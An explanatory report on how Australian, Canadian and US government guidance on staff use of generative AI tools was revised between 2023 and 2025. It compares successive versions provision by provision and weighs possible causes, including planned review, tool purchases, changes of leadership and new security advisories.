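# How government guidance on generative AI changed between 2023 and 2025, and what caused the revisions

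## The first rules of 2023 and how revisions are compared

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or computer code in response to a user's request, or prompt. The text tools run on large language models, which learn patterns from large amounts of writing and compose an answer one plausible word at a time. OpenAI released the best known of these tools, ChatGPT, in November 2022. Within about six months, governments had begun telling their staff whether and on what terms they could use such tools at work, and most of those governments revised their instructions at least once before the end of 2025. Guidance here means any document, advisory or binding, in which a government tells its staff or agencies how to use AI. It does not include laws that regulate AI companies.

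Buying software usually gives governments a chance to check its security and settle terms. ChatGPT could be used without that step because it was free to anyone with a browser. According to iTnews' *Home Affairs downplays staff code experiments with ChatGPT*, staff at Australia's Department of Home Affairs could use the tool in some circumstances from November 2022 until the department blocked it in May 2023. The department sent out a questionnaire about how staff had been using it only after the block.

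Surveys suggest that this was common. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026), in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, estimate that 22% of British public sector workers used generative AI in 2023 and 55% in March 2025. Only 32% of respondents to the 2023 survey reported clear guidance from their workplace. The 2025 respondents came from an online panel whose members may be keener on technology than their colleagues, so the 2025 figure is probably too high.

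Officials had two main worries. One was that the government loses control of text typed into a public tool, meaning a service on the supplier's standard consumer terms, such as the free version of ChatGPT. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which handles buildings and purchasing for other federal agencies, said in June 2023 that the supplier can use what people type to train the model, which may later reveal it to somebody else. Even a harmless-looking question can disclose government plans. If an official asks for arguments in favour of a tax that ministers have not yet announced, the supplier can infer that they are considering it.

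The other worry was that the tools could make mistakes that were hard to notice. The UK government's *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI*, first issued in June 2023, warned that they produce credible-looking text and can answer the same question differently when asked again. The tools choose plausible words without checking facts, so a false sentence reads as smoothly as a true one. An official who knows the subject may catch the mistake, but one who used the tool because the subject was unfamiliar probably won't.

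### Blocks and conditional permission

The first rules took one of two forms. Some agencies blocked public tools. Mike Pezzullo, then the top official at Australia's Home Affairs department, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that he had ordered a suspension, according to iTnews' *Home Affairs blocks public servants from using ChatGPT*. Parts of the department could still apply for access with a business case, but Pezzullo doubted that answering ministers' mail faster would qualify. Several US agencies, including GSA, also combined a block with exceptions on request.

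Elsewhere, staff could use generative AI under certain conditions. The Administration for Children and Families, part of the US health department, issued an interim policy in the same weeks. According to Federal News Network's summary of its six considerations, staff were to keep personal and health data out of chatbots, learn how the tools work, and not rely on them for decisions, among other things.

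Think Digital's *Generative AI in the Public Sector* (2024), a consultancy's review of nine guidelines from bodies including the city of San José and the European Commission, found similar conditions in all of them. All nine advised against or forbade putting sensitive or personal information into public tools, and all warned that outputs can be wrong. Checking the output was the most common form of human control. Most asked staff to disclose AI use, and people remained responsible for the finished work. Many described themselves as living documents, open to revision.

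In practice, the blocks were closer to the conditional rules than the word "block" suggests. Both kept internal data out of public tools, and both left some room for harmless queries. They differed over who decides. Pezzullo did not want a situation "where an officer can individually decide", whereas the conditional rules left that judgement to the officer. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) found no government-wide ban on the technology in any member or candidate country, though Germany and the United States did not take part in the survey behind that finding.

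### What kind of document, what kind of tool, what kind of information

A change of wording matters more in an enforced order than in advisory guidance. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the federal government on technology, helped to write an advisory guide in July 2023. Its chief executive, Chris Fechner, described the guide as a supplement to agencies' own policies, not a replacement, according to iTnews' *Government's "interim" generative AI guide emphasises low-risk use cases*. An agency that had already blocked ChatGPT could keep blocking it. GSA's rule of June 2023, by contrast, was a security order that covered every employee and contractor, and the agency's IT staff enforced it with network blocks and monitoring.

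Memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose instructions bind federal agencies, rank higher. *Office of Management and Budget (OMB)* (Riccard, Brass and Schwemle, 2023) describes it as overseeing the agencies on the president's behalf. A cabinet position, such as the one Dutch ministers took on generative AI in 2023, records what the government has collectively agreed and leaves ministries to work out how to apply it.

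Canada is unusually clear about which documents are binding. Under the *Foundation Framework for Treasury Board Policies*, the policies, directives and standards issued by the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the public service, are mandatory, while its guidelines and tools are voluntary. Canada's first guide on generative AI, published in 2023, is voluntary.

How to read a revision depends on the kind of document. Removing a sentence from an OMB memorandum gives every federal agency more discretion at once, while removing it from an advisory guide need not change anything in an agency that has its own rule. A requirement that moves from a guideline into a directive becomes stricter even if its wording stays the same. One binding document can also lead to many others. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability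 Office (GAO), Congress's audit body, notes that OMB's April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, required agencies to develop their own policies on acceptable use of generative AI. A cluster of agency policies after that date may therefore result from a single White House decision. Data protection law still applies whatever the guidance permits.

The second question is which tool a rule covers. A contracted tool is a commercial service whose supplier has agreed with the government on how data is handled. An in-house tool runs in the government's own computing environment, often on top of a commercial model. Pezzullo made this distinction at the 2023 hearing, contrasting ChatGPT with a "proprietary engagement" in which the department knows where its data is held. Think Digital found the same distinction in the Canadian, New Zealand and British guidelines, which allowed personal data in systems the agency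 controlled, given suitable safeguards.

The 2023 British guidance gave an example from health care in which analysts had looked for patterns of risk in reports on childbirth, using a tool on a government server and data that could not identify patients. The guidance called this a safe use of information and noted that specialists would not generally use public tools for such work.

Some products are hard to classify as public or contracted. In November 2023 the Australian agencies recommended applying their advice on public tools to the enterprise version of Microsoft Copilot, so for a time they treated one contracted tool much like a public one.

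The third element is information classification. Governments grade information by the damage its disclosure would do and mark documents accordingly. A rule on AI can then set the highest grade that staff may enter into a given tool. *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Large Language Models* (2023), a briefing by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), is marked OFFICIAL, which in Australia denotes routine government business. In the United States, "controlled unclassified information" is material that is not secret but still needs protection. GSA barred it from chatbot prompts, along with personal data and internal drafts.

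The British rule of 2023 also excluded anything that would reveal the government's unannounced intentions, whatever its marking, and San José advised staff to enter only information that was ready for public disclosure. A revision can change how sensitive the information staff enter may be and leave the rest of the document as it was. Under Australia's *Guidance on Government use of Public Generative AI Tools* (2026), staff may use public tools with government information that is neither classified nor sensitive.

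### Comparing two versions

Comparing two versions of a rule starts with breaking each into provisions on who may use a tool, which tools are allowed, what information may be used with them, who must approve the use, what checks are required, and what must be disclosed. The provisions are then matched by subject, since drafters often move text around. Each is marked as looser if it allows more, tighter if it allows less, dropped if it has disappeared without a substitute, or added if it is new. Checking for a substitute means looking beyond the document, because a missing paragraph may have moved into a security manual or a mandatory training course.

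Australia's November 2023 revision shows how the marks apply. It removed a chart for a first assessment of high-risk uses, which counts as dropped, and included a new example of basic data analysis on public data, which counts as added. The July version had identified AI-written code as high risk, and the November version gave advice on using it responsibly. That looks like loosening, although a cautious reader might call it clarification.

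The comparison has to keep the type of tool constant, or it will record changes incorrectly. Suppose the 2023 version forbids personal data in "these tools", meaning public chatbots, and the 2025 version allows it in an approved assistant under contract. Recording this as a loosened rule on personal data could be a mistake, because the rule for public tools may not have changed. The permission for the contracted assistant is an addition.

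A rule's length is a poor guide to its strictness. GSA's 2023 order was three pages long, and one sentence of it was enough to block every public chatbot from the agency's network. A later directive cancelled the order and, according to GSA's *AI compliance plan* (2025), expanded on the earlier controls. But longer text and more controls don't show whether staff could open a chatbot, which was the question most of them cared about and has to be checked separately. A revision can also make a rule both shorter and much stricter, for example by replacing ten pages of advice on careful use with a one-line ban. Public policy scholars similarly distinguish density, the number of policy instruments, from intensity, the content of those instruments. *Measuring environmental policy change*, by Knill, Schulze and Tosun, applies this distinction to clean air policy. The four marks track something closer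 to intensity.

They also describe only the written rule. In *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of British local authorities, participants reported that council staff were secretly putting internal case notes into public chatbots, years after the national government advised civil servants never to do so. Council staff are not civil servants, but the example is still a reason not to infer behaviour from a written rule. The OECD's *Generative AI experimentation in government* (2026), a review of official guidelines in 14 countries, found that few governments systematically measure compliance.

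### Grading the evidence for a trigger

A trigger is an event or pressure that caused a revision to come when it did or take the form it did. Evidence for a trigger has three grades: stated, when the government names the trigger publicly; documented, when internal papers show it; and timing-only, when the supposed trigger merely came shortly before the revision.

In November 2023, the Australian agencies explained in the change log of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Interim guidance on government use of public generative AI tools* (2023) that they had removed the risk chart after feedback about its clarity and consistency. Stated reasons deserve some suspicion, since a government would rather credit feedback than an embarrassing leak, but they commit the government to an account that others can check.

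Documented evidence often reaches the public through freedom of information requests, as the briefing from the prime minister's department did. Internal papers have their own bias. Officials prepared that briefing for a parliamentary hearing, so it partly reflects the questions they expected. The concern they expressed in it about the speed of AI innovation shows that they were thinking about new models, but not that a new model changed a rule.

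Political scientists use similar categories in process tracing, a method for reconstructing causes within a single case. Blatter, in *Taking Terminology and Timing Seriously*, treats "confessions" and "smoking guns" as the typical observations that support a causal claim, which correspond roughly to stated and documented evidence. Mahoney separates three things an investigator has to establish: that a first event took place, that a later outcome took place, and that the first caused the second. Timing-only evidence covers only the first two.

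GSA's order shows why comparing dates is not enough to establish what caused a revision. Cooper (2023), in *GSA Issues Interim Rule for Controlled Access to Generative AI*, reported in June 2023 that the order would be valid until 30 June 2024. GSA had therefore set a date for reconsidering its rule a year ahead, and whatever happened in AI in the spring of 2024 would look like the cause to anyone who compared only the dates. Some AI company releases a notable model or has a notable mishap nearly every month, so almost any revision has a plausible trigger just before it. A long gap can also hide a real cause, because an incident in autumn may persuade officials to change a rule that they then leave alone until its review the next summer.

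The order of events can still rule out some causes, since an event that came after a revision cannot have caused it. More than one of the remaining causes may apply. For example, a review date can explain when a rule changed, while a newly signed contract explains what the new rule allowed.

### Five explanations

Governments themselves favour the explanation that the first rules were provisional and changed on schedule. Britain's Central Digital and Data Office took this line from the start in *The use of generative AI in government* (2023), which promised a review after six months. A second explanation is that restrictions ease once a government has approved or bought tools it trusts. This is implicit in Pezzullo's testimony and in the Australian advice to move to commercial arrangements as soon as possible. Riccard and colleagues see OMB as an office that may act for the president's own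 policy preferences, and on that view a change of political leadership should lead to new rules. Security officials have reason to expect that incidents drive revision, with each leak or public error producing a stricter rule. Those at the US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, justified their block of May 2023 by the risk of data breaches. Finally, officials at four of the 12 agencies that GAO studied told the auditors that the technology's rapid evolution complicates making policy for it, which fits the view that new models' abilities and risks force governments to revise.

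## Planned review: Australia and Canada

Australia and Canada are good places to test governments' preferred explanation for the revisions, that they are planned updates to provisional guidance. In each country, one central body has written most of the federal guidance since 2023 and has given reasons for at least one revision. Neither country changed its governing party between 2023 and 2025, so a change of political leadership is a less likely cause than in the United States or Britain.

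In mid-2023 the first drafters had to guess which uses were dangerous and how staff would read the warnings. Officials across government then found out where the guesses were wrong by applying the text to their own work. In announcing its November 2023 update, the Digital Transformation Agency (2023) said that the July guidance had become one of the most visited resources on its site, and it gave user feedback and changing technology as its reasons for the revision. In a covering message to departments, Canada's chief information officer called the first *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence (AI)* (Government of Canada, 2023) preliminary and promised to keep developing it. The second version credits feedback from inside government and from outside experts. In these two countries, the governments' own statements support planned review more than any other explanation.

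Political scientists call this kind of change policy learning. Peter Hall's *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (1993) defines it as a deliberate attempt to adjust a policy's goals or techniques in response to past experience and new information.

That definition is so broad that almost any revision would count as learning, since a leak is past experience and a new model is new information. The planned-review view is worth testing only in a narrower form, in which the review routine itself (a review date, user comments, an agency's own trials) explains when the rules changed and what the new ones allowed.

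### Australia's interim guidance of 2023

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Interim guidance for agencies on government use of generative Artificial Intelligence platforms* (2023), released on 21 July, limited staff use of public tools to low-risk situations. Staff could not enter large amounts of government data, enter classified, sensitive or confidential information, use the tools to deliver services or make decisions, or put AI-written code into government systems. They could enter government information only if it was already public or an employee with formal authority had judged it suitable for release.

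In one worked example, an official named Roque is writing the requirements for an urgent tender and wants a chatbot to check a technical point about monitor resolutions. Roque may ask the question but should not mention the tender, because the supplier could infer from that word and a government email address that an agency was about to buy something.

The second version, of 22 November, opened with two "golden rules". Staff should be able to explain and take ownership of their advice and decisions, and they should assume that anything they entered into a public tool could become public. The rule on what information they could enter stayed the same, almost word for word.

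The November text also loosened several other provisions. It dropped the limit to low-risk situations and told staff to weigh benefits and risks case by case. The Digital Transformation Agency recorded the removal of its risk chart in the change log but did not mention the end of the low-risk limit. Code that the July text had kept out of government systems could now go in once someone with the right skills had reviewed it, so the new advice on code went beyond clarification. The July text had also excluded any use that delivered services or made decisions. Of these restrictions, the November text kept only the July ban on letting a tool make the final decision.

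One change, however, tightened the guidance for agencies that had relied on a contract with the supplier. In July, a tool counted as public if the agency had neither assessed its security nor signed a contract with the supplier. In November, the Digital Transformation Agency defined a tool as public unless the agency using it had assessed it and approved it for classified or sensitive data. A contract alone no longer exempted a tool, so the enterprise version of Copilot fell under the advice on public tools.

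The agency also added advice that staff should take training, check outputs for bias against particular groups, consider whether their use of Indigenous data met the expectations of First Nations peoples, and ask whether an older tool would be cheaper or safer. Anyone who built a process on generative AI had to keep monitoring it, because suppliers update their models.

The agency did not publish the user comments, so there is no way to check which changes users asked for. Comments could well have prompted much of the revision, and readers may plausibly have complained about a chart that seemed to forbid tasks the rest of the text allowed. Lucy Poole, the agency's acting chief executive, also presented the update alongside a forthcoming trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, a contracted tool that agencies tested from January to June 2024. The agency was therefore already considering purchasing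 at the first revision.

### The binding policy of September 2024

The *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* took effect on 1 September 2024. Unlike the interim guidance, which was advice, it was binding on federal agencies outside defence and intelligence. According to iTnews' *Gov agencies have six months to disclose how they use AI*, it had two mandatory requirements. Each agency had to make someone accountable for carrying out the policy, and within six months it had to publish a statement on how it used AI, to be reviewed at least once a year.

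The Digital Transformation Agency's *Enable and prepare* lists reporting any new high-risk use to the agency among the accountable official's duties. Training for all staff was "strongly recommended". All of these provisions count as added, but none changed what an individual official could type into a chatbot, because the interim guidance stayed in place alongside the policy.

The policy's drafters also gave a new reason, arguing that public distrust of the government's use of AI slowed adoption. That concern came from public opinion, not from officials who had found the interim guidance hard to follow. At the launch, the finance minister, Katy Gallagher (2024), in *New policy for the use of AI in government*, promised feedback mechanisms that would keep the policy adaptable. The text of the policy, which the policy library APO reproduces in part, ties later versions to changes in technology,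 practice and regulation, but these conditions don't set a date for review.

In July 2025 the agency added a technical standard, which *DTA releases guidance for govt use of public GenAI tools* (Pollock, 2025) describes as a resource for agencies that deliver services with AI.

### October 2025: routine information in public tools

The second version of the interim guidance lasted almost 23 months, until two changes in October 2025. The Department of Home Affairs, which had blocked ChatGPT for its own staff in 2023, runs the government's security rules, the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF). According to its *Protective Security Policy Advisories under the PSPF* (2025), the department confirmed on 7 October that agencies could use generative AI with OFFICIAL information, meaning the material of routine business. On 13 October, the Digital Transformation Agency replaced the interim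 guidance with two new texts, one for staff and one for agencies.

The Digital Transformation Agency's guidance for staff, *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly*, changed what they could enter into a public tool.

| Information | Interim guidance, 2023 | Guidance of October 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already public | Allowed | Allowed | None |
| Routine (OFFICIAL) but unreleased | Only if an employee with authority judged it fit for release | Allowed, subject to the agency's own policy | Loosened |
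| OFFICIAL: Sensitive and above | Not allowed | Not allowed | None |
| Personal | Not allowed | Not allowed | None |
| Other people's copyright material | Allowed, after thought about the owner's rights | Not allowed | Tightened |

The second row matters most in daily work. For example, in 2023 an official who wanted a chatbot to shorten a draft procedure for booking meeting rooms first needed someone to decide that the draft was fit for release. From October 2025 the official could paste it in, provided that the agency allowed public tools.

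The staff text still advises people to assume that anything they enter could become public. In 2023 this was the reason to enter only information fit for release. The agency has since dropped that restriction but kept the assumption, which makes sense only if the government now accepts that some routine, unreleased material may get out. The agency's three new principles also omit an earlier warning that a supplier could piece together sensitive facts from many harmless entries, so the warning counts as dropped.

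After the October change, staff could do something the interim guidance had told them not to do. The change can also be read as confirming something the security rules had never forbidden, since the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) said the Home Affairs advisory gave agencies "certainty", and Home Affairs itself referred to agencies' existing responsibilities. Mallesons' *Not sensitive?*, a law firm's note to clients, describes the new texts as a shift from a cautionary position towards controlled access, which seems right.

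The choice of tools became more restricted at the same time. The Department of Home Affairs' *Policy Advisory* requires agencies to assess a supplier for foreign ownership, control or influence before giving access to its products, unless the supplier is OpenAI, Anthropic or a hosting company that the government has certified. There are 16 certified companies, including Google and Microsoft, so 18 suppliers are exempt from the assessment. Home Affairs had banned products from the Chinese supplier DeepSeek on government devices earlier in the year.

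The change for agencies was mostly in attitude. The default was caution in July 2023, but the Digital Transformation Agency's *Managing access to public generative AI tools* makes enabling access the default "where appropriate", with controls such as blocks on file uploads and warning screens. The agency mainly argues that restrictive policies lead staff to use the tools without their employer's knowledge. It adds that people learn to judge AI output by working with it, so a block leaves them unprepared.

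This is the best Australian evidence for learning from experience, because it is a conclusion about how earlier restrictions had worked. But the agency published no figures with it and did not name the agencies where it had seen hidden use. It also gave a reason unrelated to most experience of the rules, which was that suppliers had built generative AI into search engines and office software, so staff could be using it without knowing.

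### The AI Plan and version 2.0 of the policy

In November 2025 the government published its AI Plan for the Australian Public Service. Gallagher's aim was for every public servant to have secure generative AI on their laptop, according to iTnews' *Home Affairs to unleash AI on sensitive government data*, and departments had to appoint a chief AI officer by July 2026. The initiatives in the Digital Transformation Agency's *The Vision* include a secure chat tool for the whole service and clear rules on using public tools with information up to OFFICIAL. The rules on public tools were largely in place a month before the plan was published.

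The plan also made the Digital Transformation Agency responsible for updating the binding policy. Version 2.0 took effect on 15 December 2025, and the agency staggered the deadlines for the policy's new duties, setting the first for 15 June 2026 and the rest for December 2026 (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026).

By June, each agency needed a strategic position on adopting AI. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Strategy and oversight* requires this position to emphasise how the agency will find and take up opportunities. By December, each agency needed working procedures for approving and overseeing uses of AI, handling incidents, and letting staff and the public report safety concerns. Each use within the policy's scope must have an accountable owner and be listed in an internal register, and the agency must assess its impact before deployment. These requirements were all new. The policy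 also tightened its guidance on AI training for all staff, from recommended to mandatory.

The Digital Transformation Agency tried to limit the burden. Its *Implementation* (2025) explains that agencies may group uses of some general-purpose tools instead of treating each one separately, and that the exemption for defence and intelligence continues. The duties are still much heavier than the two in the 2024 version. When it announced the new duties, the agency mentioned the plan, faster adoption and public trust, and said much less about comments on the first version (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025).

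### Canada's two versions

Canada's main text is a voluntary guide from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. The first version, *Guide on the use of Generative AI* (early September 2023), introduced the "FASTER" principles, under which institutions should be fair, accountable, secure, transparent, educated and relevant in their use of the tools. The secretariat advised against using generative AI where factual accuracy mattered, and against putting personal information into a tool unless a contract with the supplier covered how the information would be used and protected.

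The current text is the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence*, which still carries the label "second version". The word "preliminary" has gone from its introduction, and a section that used to cover "challenges and concerns" now covers "challenges and opportunities". The larger changes are these:

- The secretariat added examples of low-risk uses, such as an email inviting colleagues to a team event, and of higher-risk ones, such as a chatbot for the public. Institutions should try the low-risk kind first.
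- It added a list of institutions' responsibilities. They should train staff, provide secure tools, monitor the results, and consult unions and clients before high-risk deployments. They should also allow access to online generative AI tools, in line with an existing policy on digital services.
- It replaced the contract test for personal information. Staff must not enter such information into public online tools, because that would be an unlawful disclosure. They may enter it into systems that the government controls or configures, if suitable protections are in place.
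- It tightened security review. Staff who wanted to use generative AI with protected information had to consult the chief security officer under the first version, and now have to get that officer's approval.
- It added rules on records. Officials must document decisions of business value, such as the decision to deploy a tool, but usually need not keep what they generate while drafting an email.

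The new test for personal information is harder to classify than the others because its effect depends on the tool. The rule for public tools is as strict as before, but now includes a legal reason. Use with in-house tools is now explicitly permitted, where the first version only implied it. The rule tightened for contracted tools that the government neither controls nor configures, since entering personal information into them may no longer be allowed even if the contract protects the data.

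Consultation could easily have produced most of these changes. The first guide had five frequently asked questions and the current one has ten. The new questions cover practical problems, such as whether to register with a work email address and what to tell people when AI helped to write something. The current guide also adds unions to the parties to consult, and includes a new passage on the low pay of workers who label training data. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also tried the tools itself, using Copilot to help edit its one-page summary, *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in your daily work*, according to a footnote in the document.

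The date of the second version is uncertain. The government's publications catalogue holds a copy of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the use of generative AI* (2024) with 12 February 2024 on the cover, but the wording inside, including the last-modified date on the final page, is from September 2023. The catalogue may have taken in an old file when the new version came out, but the cover does not prove that. *Guide on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the AI policy database of Universidad de los Andes in Colombia, quotes the second version's wording from a text dated 3 June 2025, so that wording was in place by then. The entry also counts four updates to the guide by that date. Canada has therefore been changing the text without renumbering it or listing the changes, so readers cannot tell when each change was made or why.

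### Feedback and timing

In both countries, feedback explains the content of the revisions better than their timing. Australia's first revision came after four months and its second after almost two years, though the agency had called the guidance interim and iterative throughout. Comments from users must have kept arriving in between without prompting a revision, so they seem unlikely to have set the date of the second, which came six days after an advisory from another department.

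The OECD gives a more direct reason in its database of national AI policies, recording that the Digital Transformation Agency updated the guidance to complement new Home Affairs advice on using official information with public tools. That makes sense because the agency could encourage access, but Home Affairs owned the security rules and could set the rule on OFFICIAL information for everyone. The OECD entry also connects the guidance with the AI Plan, but the plan came out a month later, so it cannot have prompted the update unless officials were already working from a draft.

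The planned-review view could still be right. Home Affairs wrote its advisory in consultation with the Digital Transformation Agency, which may have asked for it in response to user feedback. In that case, feedback caused both documents, and the six-day gap shows only the order of publication. No public record shows who acted first. Data leaks in Australia that year are another possible explanation for the timing.

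The trigger for version 2.0 of the policy is easier to identify, since the agency said that the AI Plan had assigned it the update. A routine review may have influenced the text, but the decision to issue an update in late 2025 came from the plan.

The Canadian secretariat promised to update its guide regularly to keep pace with technology, and the guide's page is dated 12 August 2026. Yet the text still uses ChatGPT-3.5, whose training data ends in early 2022, to show that a model's knowledge can be out of date. That model is now several generations old, so the August 2026 update was not the thorough review that the promise suggests.

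### Looser access, heavier duties

Most of the provisions that Australia loosened concern individual staff, who may now use tools beyond low-risk situations, put reviewed code into government systems and enter routine information. Almost all of the provisions on agencies were added or tightened. This difference suggests that the revisions did more than correct mistakes, since corrections would probably have loosened some rules and tightened others for both groups. Canada's second version shows the same tendency in a milder form, encouraging experimentation while adding a list of institutional responsibilities. In January 2026 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat gave departments a separate text on their duties, the *Guide on departmental AI responsibilities* (2026).

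Learning could still explain the looser rules for staff if officials deliberately started with strict rules and relaxed them as they gained confidence. But the duties on agencies need another explanation, and the government cited public trust. These duties also fit with the looser access, because once thousands of people are allowed to use a tool for many purposes, central guidance can't settle every case in advance, and someone in each agency has to know what staff are doing.

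The Australian National University runs a public tracker that archives agencies' transparency statements and records their revisions. It also labels passages that look like template text or that appear in other agencies' statements.

The tracker marks four passages as template language in the Department of Social Services' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement*, including the department's commitment to follow the policy, the name of its accountable official and its compliance table. The label "Shared with 18 other agencies" applies only to the title. The department's list of AI uses, from summarising risk registers to transcribing parliamentary hearings, is mostly its own, as is its list of four approved tools. In the Digital Transformation Agency's statement, the labels are mainly on the introduction and the lines about accountable officials. Both agencies copied the formal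 parts and wrote their own accounts of what their staff do. Two statements are too few to show how common this is.

The parts that agencies wrote themselves also show how unevenly they adopted the October 2025 change. In January 2026, three months after the central advice to enable public AI tools by default, the Department of Social Services still used technical controls to restrict them on its systems. The Department of Finance let its staff use public tools with information up to OFFICIAL, and reserved Microsoft 365 Copilot, in its own protected network, for more sensitive material. IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* reports that the department released internal guidance dated March 2026 and a further version dated April. The Australian Office of Financial Management, which manages the government's debt, said it restricted AI to approved tools within the Treasury's systems.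 All three positions are consistent with the guidance, which leaves the decision to each agency.

The clearest example of a scheduled review in either country is the Digital Transformation Agency's own transparency statement. The agency published its first full statement on 4 December 2024, and the policy required a review within a year. To meet that deadline, the agency updated the statement on 1 December 2025. The main change was that the agency now described itself as adopting AI rather than trialling it, because Microsoft 365 Copilot, a contracted tool, had passed its trial and become a regular tool for staff.

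## Approved tools and purchases: US agencies

Copilot's move from trial to regular tool in Australia fits the second explanation for the revisions, that rules change when a government acquires a tool it trusts. US agencies allow a better test of this explanation because they wrote their own rules and got their tools at different times.

Acquiring a generative AI tool can lead an agency to loosen its rules for that tool and tighten them for others. The main worry in 2023 was that an agency would lose control of whatever its staff typed into a public tool. An agency can now sign a contract that forbids the supplier to train models on that text, or run the tool itself and keep the text on its own systems. The worry then no longer justifies keeping internal documents out of the new tool, though it still applies to other chatbots. Blocking those chatbots also becomes less of a burden, since staff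 who want help with a draft can use the new tool.

Purchases of trusted tools would explain why some US agencies both tightened and relaxed their rules within a few months. The other explanations fit this poorly, since incidents should mostly make rules stricter and a government keen on AI should mostly relax them. If the purchase explanation is right, agencies should change their rules soon after buying tools, and those without a trusted tool should keep their blocks.

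### The General Services Administration

In June 2023, GSA ordered that public third-party language-model tools "shall be blocked from the GSA network" and from its devices. Staff who wanted an exception had to fill in a form describing their intended use.

GSA treated other kinds of tool differently from the start. It could run its own model once it had assessed and authorised the system, which could also handle personal data with specific authorisation. Coding tools could access GSA's non-public code only if the model's owner had an explicit policy never to keep it or train on it. The order therefore already included the basic idea behind the purchase explanation, that staff could do more once the agency had its own approved tools. The chatbot GSA later gave its staff let them do much more than before, but through a route the agency had left open in 2023.

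A new directive replaced the order in 2024, the year it was due to expire. GSA did not open its own chatbot to all staff until March 2025, so the expiry date explains the timing of the replacement better than an acquisition does.

The chatbot drew on models from several companies, including Anthropic and Meta, according to *GSA debuts new generative AI tool for workers*, an article in the government technology publication FedScoop. GSA kept the models apart from its internal knowledge bases, logged the prompts, and built in controls to stop people sharing personal or sensitive information. Even with its own tool, the agency did not immediately allow sensitive data. FedScoop cites a Wired report that the tool had been in development for months before the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, sped up its rollout.

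GSA found that about 35% of its employees tried the chatbot in the first five weeks, with a median of six prompts each. In a later survey of 281 staff, 39 had never used it but did use other AI tools. The barrier they chose most often was that they already had a different tool. GSA's list of the tools available at the time includes ChatGPT and Gemini. GSA had blocked ChatGPT in 2023, but it therefore made it available to at least some staff before August 2025, when it signed a government-wide deal with OpenAI. Some of them may have had access through the exceptions process.

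Also in August 2025, GSA launched USAi, a free platform on which any federal agency could try different models for chat, coding and summarising. GSA explains in *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi* that concerns about data and control in commercial products had shown the need for a platform run by the government. USAi began as a six-month trial, with a dedicated environment for each partner agency.

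According to Federal News Network, chief information officer David Shive signed the 2023 block that kept outside chatbots off the network. He was still in the post when the government launched its own alternative, USAi, and he praised it. The arrival of that alternative explains the shift more easily than a change of personnel does.

### Homeland Security

By contrast, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes the Coast Guard, immigration enforcement and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, first allowed commercial chatbots and then banned them.

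Eric Hysen, then chief information officer of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), signed the department's first rule on 24 October 2023. He wrote that the department "must enable and encourage DHS personnel to responsibly use commercial products", according to FedScoop's *DHS releases commercial generative AI guidance*. Staff could use conditionally approved tools with "open-source information", meaning information that was already public. The first approved tools included ChatGPT, Claude 2, Bing Chat and the image generator DALL-E 2. Hysen suggested using them to write first drafts, research public material and prepare for meetings.

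MeriTalk, another trade publication, describes a four-step process for deciding whether each tool was suitable. Employees also needed a manager's permission and had to attend a training session, according to Hysen in FedScoop's *Homeland Security employees expressing ‘good interest’ in using public generative AI tools*.

DHS had not bought these tools in the usual sense. Its privacy assessment described them as commercial tools that it had not procured for specific missions (DHS, 2023). Hysen said the department was working with the companies on suitable terms of service, so the tools fell somewhere between public and contracted. Still, DHS permitted their use more than a year before it had its own chatbot, which counts against the strict form of the purchase explanation. Hysen gives much of the credit to the homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, who had tried ChatGPT privately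 soon after its release and asked how the department could use it.

DHS built its in-house tool, DHSChat, with the same underlying technology and ran it in a secure environment. In *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools*, Boyce (2024) announced in December 2024 that DHSChat was open to the roughly 19,000 headquarters staff and to pilot users in ten of the department's agencies. Both groups could use it with non-public data. Boyce, who directed the department's AI Corps, also wrote that thousands of employees had trained on the commercial tools and were using them, and did not suggest that this would stop.

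In May 2025 the department ended that permission. In June, Murray (2025) told Coast Guard members in *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools* to stop using commercial tools for work immediately and cancel any subscriptions. Three government tools replaced them: DHSChat, the Army's CamoGPT and the Air Force's NIPRGPT.

| Date | Commercial tools at DHS | DHSChat |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Allowed with public information, after training and a manager's approval | Not yet available |
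| December 2024 | Still allowed with public information | Open to headquarters staff and pilot users, with non-public data |
| June 2025 | Not allowed | Open to the whole Coast Guard, with personal and some sensitive data |

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Guide to USCG-Authorized Generative AI Tools* allows ordinary controlled unclassified information in all three replacement tools, but allows personal data, law enforcement material and sensitive security information only in DHSChat.

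DHS banned ChatGPT under a president who wanted the government to adopt AI faster, but DHSChat could do much of the same work, and staff could use it with documents that the 2023 rule had kept out of ChatGPT. An official who wanted people to use AI more could reasonably prefer one tool for working documents to several limited to published ones. DHSChat may not have replaced everything, because the 2023 list had included an image generator, while Boyce mentioned only text, code and data entry.

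The link between DHSChat and the ban is an inference, since Murray explains what staff must use instead but not why the department acted. The timing gives it some support, because DHSChat opened to the whole Coast Guard within weeks of the ban. But the previous leadership had launched DHSChat without withdrawing the commercial tools, and a new president took office between the launch and the ban. Having an in-house chatbot made the ban much less disruptive but did not require it. The department also kept some exceptions, including one for the acting head of its cybersecurity agency, who last used ChatGPT that July, according to Public TV.

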